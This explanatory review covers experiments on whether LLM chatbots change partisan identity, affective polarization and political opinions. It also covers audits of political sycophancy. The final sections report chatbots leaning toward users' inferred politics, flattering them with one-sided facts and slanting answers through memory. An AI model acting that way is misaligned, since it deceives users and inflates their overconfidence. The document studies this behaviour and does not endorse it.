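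The researchers proposed this explanation before testing the chatbots on people. In *Simulating In- and Out-Group Engagement with LLM Chatbots*, a report from a June 2025 workshop, Bruns (2025) wrote that two of them expected disagreement from the in-party to make it look less uniform, and agreement from the out-party to make it look less different and extreme. Taken together, the two surprising bots reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones, and perceived issue polarization by 6.7 points more, though the researchers added this comparison after planning the study.

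However, a simpler explanation fits most of the results. Perhaps people just like groups that agree with them, and surprise plays no part. Carol would then like Republicans more because a Republican bot agrees with her, and Democrats less because a Democratic bot disagrees. The two explanations differ on what should happen when a Democratic bot agrees with her. Her feelings should stay the same if only surprises matter, but she should like Democrats more if agreement is enough. Kim and colleagues could not test this properly because every participant talked politics with a partisan bot.

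It is also unclear why judging the speaker as an individual would change feelings about the group. Carol could decide that a Republican bot that wants gun control is an unusual Republican and keep her opinion of the others. Participants tended to say that the surprising bots represented their parties poorly, yet their feelings toward those parties still changed. The researchers did not ask whether people felt surprised or had begun to think about individuals, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

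The bots' instructions are a further complication. Kim and colleagues told only the disagreeing bots that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other. They also told these bots to correct that misperception, and gave examples such as Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate. A disagreeing bot may therefore have presented the parties as less uniform than participants thought, whatever it said about the issue being discussed.

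This could help explain why even the disagreeing out-party bot, which took the position people expected, made them 2.3 points warmer toward its party. Kim and colleagues suggest that its polite tone may be partly responsible. Many participants didn't notice the disagreement. Only 63% said the out-party bot mostly disagreed with them, and only 54% said so of the disagreeing in-party bot. Among people who recognized their bot's stance, the disagreeing out-party bot no longer had a significant effect on warmth, but the effects of the two surprising bots remained. People who notice disagreement may differ from those who don't, so this check is less reliable than the main comparison.

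### What the comparison group leaves unknown

People who talked with an in-party bot that disagreed with them felt 2.3 points cooler toward their own party than people whose in-party bot agreed with them. Disagreement may have weakened people's feelings for their party, agreement may have strengthened them, or both.

Changes from before to after the conversation give a hint. Kim and colleagues published a separate analysis from which we can work out how the gap in warmth changed within each group:

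| Chatbot | Change in affective polarization during the study |
|---|---|
| In-party, agreed | +1.8 |
| In-party, disagreed | −1.0 |
| Out-party, agreed | −3.0 |
| Out-party, disagreed | −0.9 |

Taken at face value, the estimate means that a few messages from an in-party bot that agreed with the participant widened the gap by 1.8 points, almost two thirds of the 2.7-point difference between the two in-party bots in this analysis. The disagreeing bot would then have had little effect, and the more important result would be that agreement increases polarization.

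But participants also spent several minutes choosing a political issue and writing about it, which might have widened the gap by itself. If so, the agreeing in-party bot may have had no effect, in which case the disagreeing one would have narrowed the gap by the full 2.7 points. A group that wrote about an issue and then chatted about something unrelated to politics would have settled the question. The analysis also covers only the gap, so we can't tell whether people who heard agreement became warmer toward their own party, which would suggest a stronger attachment, or just colder toward the other one.

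It matters which explanation is right because people who can choose their own chatbot may avoid the kinds that narrowed the gap in this experiment. Participants were most satisfied with the in-party bot that agreed with them, and most willing to have another conversation like it. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.8 points lower with an in-party bot that disagreed and 0.3 points lower with an out-party bot that agreed. These two bots also lowered trust in AI.

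### One month later

At least four weeks afterward, 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study. The differences in warmth toward both parties were no longer statistically significant. People who had talked with a bot that spoke for the other party and agreed with them still placed the other side somewhat closer to themselves on the issue, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

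One effect was still present after a month. People who had talked with a bot that spoke for their own party but disagreed with them still saw more distance between their own position and that of their party's supporters, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 right after the conversation. Suppose Carol had rated her agreement with stricter gun laws at 95 and guessed that other Democrats would say 82. A month after hearing a Democratic bot disagree, she would guess about 78.

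If party loyalty is a running tally, a lasting change like this should eventually make Carol feel less warmly toward the Democrats. With the same slope of 0.3, a distance of 3.9 points would lower her warmth toward the party by about 1.2 points if guns were the only issue she cared about, but by only 0.1 if guns were one of ten equally important issues. The estimated drop at the follow-up was 0.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.7. The experiment was too small to show whether feelings slowly change to match perceptions.

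### Contact without the other person

The other paper builds on contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. The theory holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against them under favorable conditions, though researchers still dispute how strong the evidence is. Many partisans avoid the other side, so in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could stand in for the people they avoid. They ran five studies with a total of 3,960 American partisans. In most of the studies, participants asked a bot representing a typical member of the other party what that party's supporters think about either the environment or immigration. The bots did not have to agree or disagree with anyone.

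In one study, people were more willing to talk with a bot than with a human opponent. The 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and writing about their own death. The software adjusted the writing time until each person found the two about equally unpleasant, and participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, they would accept 9.7 minutes of writing to avoid a human opponent and 5.1 minutes to avoid a bot.

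The medians were much closer, at 3.4 and 3.0 minutes. A typical participant found the human only a little worse, and most of the difference in the averages came from a minority who would do a lot to avoid a human. A chatbot may be most useful to that minority, but the paper's phrase "almost twice as long" doesn't describe most partisans.

In another study, 500 participants talked about environmental policy for ten minutes with a bot that spoke for the other party. Beforehand, they guessed how much the other party's supporters cared about the environment in their own lives, on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats guessed an average of 2.2 for Republicans, who actually scored 3.7. Republicans guessed 4.0 for Democrats, who scored 4.1. After the conversation, Democrats' guesses were about 0.6 points closer to the truth and Republicans' about 0.2 points closer, even though the bots expressed more extreme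 positions than the voters they represented.

Warmth toward the other party's supporters rose from 29 to 34 degrees in the same study. Slightly under half of the participants raised their rating, and most of the others did not change theirs. Everyone in the study talked with an out-party bot, so some of the increase might have come from answering the same questions twice.

Two studies of Democrats dealt with that problem by adding control groups. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking with a Republican bot, arguing with a bot about whether cats are better than dogs, or playing Space Invaders. Those who talked with the Republican bot then rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 in each of the other groups. The other study, with 1,104 Democrats, used five-minute chats and found a difference of almost 10 degrees, about as large as the effect of the perfect-day calls with human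 opponents.

The gains in warmth ranged from 4 to 12 degrees across studies. They are hard to compare with the 4.3 degrees in Kim and colleagues' experiment because its comparison group also talked about politics with a partisan bot.

### A real conversation afterward

Lira Luttges and colleagues also had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for the same amount of time. Participants chose after five minutes with either an out-party bot or the cats-and-dogs bot, which served as the control, and they had to do what they chose. Among those who had talked with the out-party bot, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

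This is stronger evidence than a thermometer rating because the choice had consequences. But the effect was modest. It was statistically significant only for Republicans, although the effects for Republicans and Democrats did not reliably differ. The result also concerns willingness to meet an opponent rather than attachment to one's own party.

The warmth had mostly faded a week after the study of 1,104 Democrats, when 924 of them rated Republicans again. The difference of almost 10 degrees had shrunk to 1, which was no longer statistically significant. A different method, which ranks people's ratings instead of averaging them, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. An unplanned analysis combining this follow-up with one for the Space Invaders study also showed a small remaining effect, mostly among people with the strongest partisan feelings. The planned test of whether strong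 partisans kept more of the effect was inconclusive.

### Did people learn something, or just enjoy the chat?

According to Lira Luttges and colleagues, research on contact between people finds that lower anxiety and greater empathy matter more than knowledge of the other group. They think knowledge matters more in contact with AI, because nobody is there to judge the user or take offense, so the user can take in what the bot says about the other side. Kim and colleagues give a similar account, but in this one even a typical Republican can surprise Democrats, because their idea of Republicans is so inaccurate.

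The study's best evidence that correcting mistaken beliefs warms feelings toward the other party comes from Democrats. Those whose guesses about Republicans improved more also warmed more toward them. Among Republicans, the two changes were unrelated. Republicans had little to learn about Democrats' environmental views but still became about 3.5 degrees warmer toward Democrats, so correcting mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

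The researchers also had a language model rate the conversations. Out-party bots scored 2.8 out of 5 for contradicting stereotypes of their group, compared with 1.3 for the cats-and-dogs bot. The two kinds of bot differed much less in friendliness and empathy. But the rating instructions gave the lowest score to any bot that represented no social group, so the cats-and-dogs bot was almost certain to score low. The large gap is therefore little help in explaining why people's feelings warmed.

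The control groups also don't rule out friendliness as the reason people's feelings changed. In the Space Invaders study, the cats-and-dogs bot was about as friendly as the Republican one, but it did not speak for Republicans, so a pleasant chat with it gave Democrats no reason to think better of them. A pleasant chat with a Republican bot might have given them one. In the two latest studies, the researchers also told the out-party bots to be warm, emphasize shared values and admit where their own side gets things wrong. To test whether friendliness is enough, researchers could have a friendly Republican bot discuss cats and dogs. If Democrats still warmed toward Republicans, the change would not depend on learning about politics.

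### Is this a change in identity?

Both papers mainly measured warmth. Kim and colleagues asked the standard party identification question, including its follow-up about strength, only before the conversation. Lira Luttges and colleagues had people rate the strength of their partisan identity on a slider, but used the answers to select participants and compare strong partisans with weaker ones. Neither team asked afterward whether people said "we" about their party or took criticism of it personally.

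The results of Lira Luttges and colleagues are therefore about affective polarization. They looked at warmth toward people's own party in the study of 500 partisans, and it fell by only about 1 degree.

The disagreeing in-party bot comes closer. Kim and colleagues say it made partisans feel "less attached" to their own group, which is a stronger claim than feeling-thermometer ratings can support. Those ratings fell by 2.3 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The Connecticut letter had a somewhat larger and longer-lasting effect on party ratings.

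The one effect that lasted a month may be more relevant to identity than the cooling is, if Huddy and Bankert are right that people choose a party partly because they resemble its supporters. If Carol keeps discovering that other Democrats don't share her views, she may gradually feel less at home among them. But the finding covers only one issue, and she might equally decide that the party has room for people who disagree and feel just as much a part of it. The follow-up survey could have distinguished these reactions by including the partisan identity scale.

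## Does debating an issue with an AI that claims no party change feelings about opponents?

Debating an issue with a chatbot can make people feel warmer toward their opponents, but it changes their opinions more reliably. In several experiments, chatbots argued about a policy without claiming to speak for Democrats or Republicans, unlike Kim and colleagues' chatbots. Most of these chatbots changed people's opinions. Feelings improved less consistently, and the effect on them depended more on the chatbot's manner. The only improvement known to have lasted a month was in feelings toward undocumented immigrants, not political opponents.

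"Opponents" usually meant people who disagreed with the participant about the issue, whatever their party. A Republican who wants to end American aid to Ukraine, for example, has many opponents in his own party. Warming toward his opponents on the issue may reduce his hostility to Democrats, but the researchers did not measure that directly.

### Opinions that move without feelings

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans in December 2024 how much the next administration should support Ukraine. The scale ran from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The middle answer, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who chose it. The rest had a six-minute conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen group of about half, the chatbot argued for the middle position,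 using different arguments for people who wanted more aid and people who wanted less.

Walter calls the comparison group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in the opinion they already had. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that tries to persuade people with one that agrees with them.

After talking with the persuading chatbot, 33% of participants moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% in the other group. The average difference was 0.39 steps on the scale, or about 0.42 standard deviations. A month later, Walter sent participants a survey disguised as an unrelated study. Among the 70% who answered, the effect on opinions was still significant.

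Participants also rated their feelings toward "people with a very different opinion", how far such people shared their moral values, and how well they could understand them. Only understanding was higher in the group that talked to the persuading chatbot. That result is doubtful because Walter compared the groups' answers after the chat without adjusting for their answers before it. The persuaded group had started 2.5 points higher on understanding, so the difference may have existed before the chat. It had also started 2.7 points colder toward opponents, which could have hidden a little warming. The follow-up survey measured only opinions.

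In August 2025, Walter ran a second trial with 838 people on whether to reduce immigration. Some talked with a chatbot that steered them toward the middle. Others talked with a human who held the opposite view and would earn $1 for moving them to the middle. Others read a text that listed the same arguments. The table shows the change within each group.

| | Movement toward the middle (steps of 7) | Warmth toward opponents (0–100) | Belief that opponents share one's moral values (0–100) |
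|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.14 | +2.5* | +2.9 |
| Human opponent | 0.10* | −2.7* | −2.6* |
| Text | 0.24 | +0.7* | +0.6* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The text moved opinions at least as much as the chatbot did but barely changed feelings about opponents. The chatbot did significantly better than the human opponent on both measures of feeling, though not better than the text. The comparison with the human opponent overstates the chatbot's advantage, because people who knew they were about to talk with a human had rated opponents 9 points warmer than the other groups did before the conversation began. Some of their later cooling may have been a return to normal. Understanding of opponents, the only measure that had seemed to improve in the first trial, fell slightly in all three groups.

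Argyle, Busby and colleagues found a similar split in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which reports two larger experiments, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 challenged each participant's view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview," which draws out people's own doubts instead of giving them new arguments. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

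Opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points in nearly every condition, but willingness to see opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect mostly did not change. It rose only after the two kinds of conversation about schools, where the chatbot had often argued for tolerance of different views, including respect for opponents.

### The same argument, bluntly or while listening

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, varied how politely a chatbot argued with people. In two experiments in early 2025, they asked a total of 1,035 Americans for their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, then argued against each person's most extreme opinion for at least six messages.

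One version was blunt and avoided wording that conceded a point. Another used "receptive" language, meaning it hedged, acknowledged what the participant said and did not flatly contradict it. A third added active listening, mainly by ending its messages with questions about the participant's view. The control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

Whether the chatbot was blunt or listened made no detectable difference to persuasion. Compared with the firefighter chat, the blunt chatbot made opinions less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening one by 0.27. But the chatbot's manner had a large effect on feelings toward opponents. On a feeling thermometer for "a person who would disagree" about the issue, people who had talked with the listening chatbot warmed by 0.23 standard deviations more than the control group and 0.55 more than people who had talked with the blunt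 one.

Those two figures imply that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder toward opponents than a chat about firefighters would have. If Carol had argued with it about guns, she might have come away less sure about gun control and angrier at the people who oppose it. A persuasion test such as DeliberationBench, which records only opinions, would give the blunt and the listening chatbot about the same score.

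The harm is less certain than the benefit. Participants also rated how selfish, mean, intelligent or open-minded an opponent would be. These ratings were no worse after the blunt chatbot than after the firefighter chat, and were again best after the listening chatbot.

Which part of the listening chatbot's behavior helped is also unclear. In the first experiment, the version with receptive language but no questions left people no warmer on the thermometer than the firefighter chat did. The questions may produce the warmth while courtesy only prevents harm, but Hruschka and Appel found no reliable difference between the two polite versions, and they dropped the one without questions from the second experiment. They did not contact participants again, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted.

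### Arguing for one's own side or the other

Teachers often make students argue for a position they reject, hoping to open their minds. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether this works with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 527 American partisans to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which always took the other position, either in a debate it tried to win or in a discussion aimed at finding common ground. The median conversation lasted 16 minutes. Fifty-eight of the participants instead wrote an essay alone.

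Contrary to what Zhu and colleagues had predicted, people who argued for their own side with the AI changed more than people who argued against it. The gap between their ratings of those who agreed and those who disagreed with them shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more, and their opinions moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side. Compared with writing an essay for one's own side, arguing for it with the AI moved opinions by 0.43 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in ratings by 0.33, though with so few essay writers the result for ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

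The likely reason is that people who defend their own view hear the chatbot argue against it, while people who play devil's advocate hear a fluent defense of what they already believe. Playing devil's advocate was also unpopular, and about 17% of the people told to do it never argued against their own view.

Debating was no worse than discussing for people who argued their own side. This seems to conflict with the harm that Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot did, but the two chatbots differed in more than tone. Zhu and colleagues presented the exchange as a role-playing game, and even the debating chatbot ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. People may not mind an argument if their opponent is gracious. Tone did matter for the devil's advocates, whose feelings improved 0.26 standard deviations more after a discussion than after a debate.

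Two weeks later, 350 participants came back to argue about a different issue. Among people who had argued their own side, the gap in feelings had widened again. Zhu and colleagues now asked about opponents on the new issue, so the earlier improvement may have faded, or it may have applied only to opponents on the first issue. People had changed their opinions on the issue they argued about but not on three others.

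### Feelings about the people a policy affects

Deep canvassing is a campaign technique in which a canvasser has a long, nonjudgmental conversation with a voter and exchanges personal stories about a group the voter may be prejudiced against. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a chatbot as the canvasser. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about immigration or, in the control group, about smartphones.

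Opinions and feelings both changed slightly. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, and support for pro-immigration policies rose by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. The changes were largest when the chatbot asked about the person's own experience with immigration, the person said they had none, and the chatbot then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanging information alone did not predict change.

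A similar experiment had less durable results. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either a six-exchange chatbot conversation about transgender rights or no conversation. The chatbot fitted its arguments to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but most of the gain seems to have faded within a week. About 12% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for this.

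These experiments show that a chatbot can change feelings about a group without belonging to it. But the group they studied was undocumented immigrants, whom the policy affects, rather than political opponents. A voter who becomes more sympathetic to immigrants might become less sympathetic to voters who want to deport them, and neither team reports testing that.

### Which features move opinions, and which move feelings?

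The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Compared with | Opinions | Feelings | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | Chatbot that validated the user | 0.42 SD closer to the middle | No significant difference in warmth | Opinion effect present after a month |
| Walter, immigration | Human opponent or text | No significant difference | Warmer than after a human opponent, but not than after a text | No follow-up reported |
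| Argyle and colleagues | Message or chat about board games | 2.5 to 4 percentage points in most conditions | More respect only after conversations about schools | No follow-up |
| Hruschka and Appel, listening chatbot | Chat about firefighters | 0.27 SD less extreme | 0.23 SD warmer | No follow-up |
| Zhu and colleagues, own side | Essay for own side | 0.43 SD toward the other side | Gap 0.33 SD smaller, not quite significant | Gap wider again after two weeks, on a new issue |
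| Costello and colleagues | Chat about smartphones | 0.14 SD | Prejudice 0.12 SD lower | Prejudice still lower after five weeks |
| Crabtree and colleagues | No conversation | 0.09 to 0.29 SD, opinions and feelings together | See opinions | Much weaker after a week |

Opinions about policy seem to respond mainly to reasons, whatever the format. Walter found that a written text changed opinions as much as a conversation did, and Argyle and colleagues found that a single message worked as well as six turns. Their weakest method was the motivational interview, which supplied no new arguments. In Walter's second trial, people's opinions changed more if they said the conversation had changed how they interpreted what they already knew, and if they trusted the source. Enjoying the conversation made no difference once Walter controlled for these two factors.

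Learning new facts also seemed to help, but another of Walter's analyses shows an association of the same size in the opposite direction. The survey asked how much of the information people already knew, so Walter may have reversed the answers in only one of the analyses. All of these patterns are correlations.

Each additional argument in a chatbot conversation was associated with about 0.1 steps less movement toward the middle. Walter suspects that the extra arguments added little new information, though stubborn participants may also have prompted the chatbot to make more arguments.

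Feelings toward opponents seem to depend more on how the exchange goes. Texts and single messages barely changed them, and a blunt argument may have made them worse. In an earlier study by the Argyle team, people respected their opponents more when an AI tool improved the tone of political conversations, but they did not change their opinions, which is the reverse of the team's result on persuasion.

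People can change their opinion on an issue without changing their feelings about opponents, because the two are about different things. Carol can learn that a gun law failed without learning anything about gun owners. To think better of them, she would need a reason to believe they are decent or sensible people. A chatbot that makes their case well while treating her respectfully may provide one. Walter's chatbot gave people less reason to think better of their opponents, because it told both sides that the moderate position was best. For example, someone who wanted more aid for Ukraine heard why the current level was enough, but didn't hear why a reasonable person might want none.

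Zhu and colleagues estimated how much of the change in feelings came from the change in opinions. Opinion change could account for only 15% of the advantage of arguing one's own side. They suggest the rest came from the chatbot's receptiveness and from correcting stereotypes about opponents, but did not test either explanation.

Deep canvassing is an exception, since stories predicted changes in policy opinions as well as in prejudice. That makes sense if people's views on immigration policy depend partly on how they feel about immigrants. Views on postal voting probably don't have a similar link, because the issue isn't about a particular group of people.

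We should also be careful with the findings of no change. Walter's persuading chatbot moved people by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, which is equivalent to 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. If warmth toward opponents rose by 0.3 points for each point people moved, the rate used earlier for party feeling, it would rise by about 2 points. With 811 people and ratings as widely spread as Hruschka and Appel's, the margin of error would be about 3.3 points, so the trial could easily have missed a 2-point spillover.

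### Are people rating their opponents or the chatbot's manners?

Someone who has just had a courteous argument may be in a good mood, or may still be thinking of the chatbot when a survey asks about "a person who would disagree." Hruschka and Appel's results give this objection some support. Compared with the blunt chatbot, the listening one raised people's willingness to talk with the same chatbot again by 1.35 standard deviations, but raised their willingness to talk with a human who disagreed by only 0.29.

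Good mood alone can't explain the rest, though. The firefighter chat was also pleasant, yet people who had talked with the listening chatbot felt warmer toward opponents than those who had the firefighter chat. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, combative debates improved feelings no less than friendly discussions did, at least among people arguing their own side.

A more serious possibility is that people treat the chatbot as an example of the other side. Their feelings about opponents would then have really changed, but only from talking to one that never gets tired or insulting and keeps asking what they think. An argument with a real opponent could reverse the change. Hruschka and Appel found one sign that the effect may not carry over to other people. Participants adopted the chatbot's receptive language while talking with it, but when they later replied to another participant's opinion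 on a different topic, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else.

Tests with money have been inconclusive. In Walter's second trial, participants could give part of a dollar to someone who disagreed with them about immigration. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked with a chatbot, argued with a human or read a text. But the trial could reliably detect only differences of more than about 7 cents, or a third of the average gift.

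A useful test would compare a polite chatbot that disagrees with the user to a polite one that agrees. Walter's first trial came close to this, since its comparison chatbot was friendly and took the user's side. Warmth toward opponents did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial had no group that discussed a different topic, so we can't tell whether both chatbots warmed people toward their opponents or neither did.

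## Can a chatbot that agrees with its user strengthen partisan identity?

A chatbot that agrees with its user could strengthen partisan identity, but no published study appears to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence suggests a single conversation would have little effect. Chatbots tend to lean toward their users' political views. In some experiments, agreement from a chatbot has made people slightly more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The least studied step is whether people then feel more attached to their party.

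Suppose Carol talks to a sycophantic chatbot about politics most evenings. For the chatbot to make her a stronger Democrat just by agreeing with her opinions, four things would have to happen:

1. The chatbot infers that Carol is on the left.
2. It leans toward her views in its answers.
3. Carol becomes more certain of those views, or more extreme.
4. Her certainty becomes a stronger attachment to the Democrats, or a stronger dislike of Republicans.

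### Guessing the user's politics

People reveal a lot about their politics without naming a party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models on ten political topics in three countries. The models expressed different positions when users changed terminology, built a political assumption into the question, or stated an ideology.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a chatbot can adapt its answers to its user. If the user argues for an opinion, the model only has to agree with it. If the user mentions only an identity, the model has to infer the user's opinions from a stereotype. A chatbot told only that a user sings in an evangelical choir might wrongly treat her as a Republican and slant its answers away from her real views.

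Models may also make assumptions about users who reveal nothing about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that on 1,540 questions from Pew Research surveys, six leading models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time. It argues that such scores may partly reflect the kind of person the model infers is asking.

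ChatGPT's memory feature can also carry inferences from one conversation to the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that users may not realize this.

### Simulated users who argue their case

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested how far ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, lean toward their users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the users as five political characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines but never stated their ideology. Each tried to convince the chatbot, then ended the conversation with a codeword that showed whether it thought it had succeeded or had given up.

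The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and leaned most toward the most extreme characters. They also recommended different news sources, and even different restaurants and books, to different characters.

The chatbots leaned toward their users' views on some questions of fact more than others. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" about 60% to 70% of the time after talking with the right-wing populist, compared with more than 85% after talking with centrists and liberals. But it said no almost every time when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whichever character it had been talking to. The voting question leaves more room to hedge, because a chatbot can mention "concerns" about voting without saying anything false.

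The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates "a ceiling rather than a floor," because simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The simulated user also judged for itself whether it had won the argument. And a chatbot could agree with some of the characters' positions without flattering them. For example, the mainstream conservative thought that immigration should be legal and orderly, and the mainstream liberal thought that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe.

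The researchers therefore looked for the same tendency in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of terms that liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax." They scored the user's wording and the chatbot's wording from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). Across 7,674 political conversations, when one user scored 1 point higher than another, the chatbot's replies to that user scored 0.32 points higher on average.

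ChatGPT echoed WildChat users' vocabulary, which isn't the same as agreeing with them. If a user asks about the "death tax," it may repeat the phrase and still defend the tax. WildChat's users were also unusual. In several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers found only three people who described themselves as conservative.

### Real accounts before an election

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University ran a more realistic test, reported in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each participant's own account to ask ChatGPT about the candidates, the administration, voting advice and local election news. It asked every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

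Two other language models rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side), without knowing which ones had used memory. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

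By this measure, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

That shift is very small, about 0.08 points on the scale. Memory would have the same average effect if it moved only one answer in twelve by a full point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer with memory on would favor the user's side more than an answer with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. Carol would be very unlikely to notice this from reading the answers she gets.

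The average change was small, but individual answers could change much more. When one Democrat asked about Michigan's Senate race, with protecting democracy as the main concern, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer (0) without memory but recommended the Democratic candidate (−3) with it. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come mostly from what the answers emphasized, since memory made no substantial difference to their sources or tone.

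The two audits' results differ so much partly because they measured different things. The Princeton researchers isolated the effect of memory, using questions written by political scientists. Bisbee and colleagues simulated users who argued for their own opinions over many messages. Real users who did that would probably see the chatbot lean toward their views more than the Princeton figure suggests. That figure is also preliminary, and it may miss some personalization because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

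A chatbot can lean toward a user without reinforcing the user's views. Suppose ChatGPT's answer would be neutral without memory. With an average memory effect, Carol would get an answer at −0.08 and Frank one at +0.08. If their own opinions are at −2.5 and +2.5, both answers are still far more moderate than what they believe. This may explain a *Financial Times* finding, reported in Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, that chatbots steer hardline partisans away from the extremes even when they have information about the user's politics. In that analysis, Grok nudged people toward the center-right, and models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left.

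### Does agreement make people more certain?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with the chatbot, which was told to validate the person's view in one group, told to question it in another, and given no special instructions in the third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and health care, along with newer models.

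Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. This result is important for ordinary use because few people tell a chatbot to validate them.

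The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. People who talked with the validating chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked with the disagreeing one when the chatbots supplied facts, but the two groups did not differ when they supplied none. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but it was the one-sided facts that changed opinions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected evidence can make even a sensible person overconfident. Suppose Carol is 60% sure that a gun law reduced shootings, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The chatbot shows her two studies that found a reduction. If she thinks each study is twice as likely to turn up if the law worked, she updates:

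new odds = 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 mean that she is now 86% sure. But if the chatbot chose those studies because they fit her view, it would probably have found two such studies whether or not the law worked. In that case, they give her no evidence either way, and she should still be 60% sure. Her mistake is to treat the chatbot as neutral. Rathje and colleagues found the same mistake in their participants, who saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

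In another experiment, conversations meant to strengthen people's political views had no detectable effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports this preregistered trial of 1,968 people, for which the researchers published their plan in advance. They instructed GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, or to talk about something other than politics. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it, and the effect lasted up to 21 days.

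The trial was probably large enough to detect a change like the one Rathje and colleagues reported. If its three groups were equal in size and confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points, so the trial would usually detect a 4-point rise. The results may conflict because the studies covered different issues. Gun control and abortion divide the parties sharply, and a chatbot can draw on many partisan arguments about them, while people's views on housing may be less settled. The trial's use of an older model may also explain the difference, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

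British experiments also give reason for doubt. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people used chatbots to look up facts about political issues. Researchers instructed some of the chatbots to be sycophantic or persuasive, but people who used these formed much the same beliefs as people who used standard models. A chatbot may have less to agree with when people look up facts than when they discuss their opinions.

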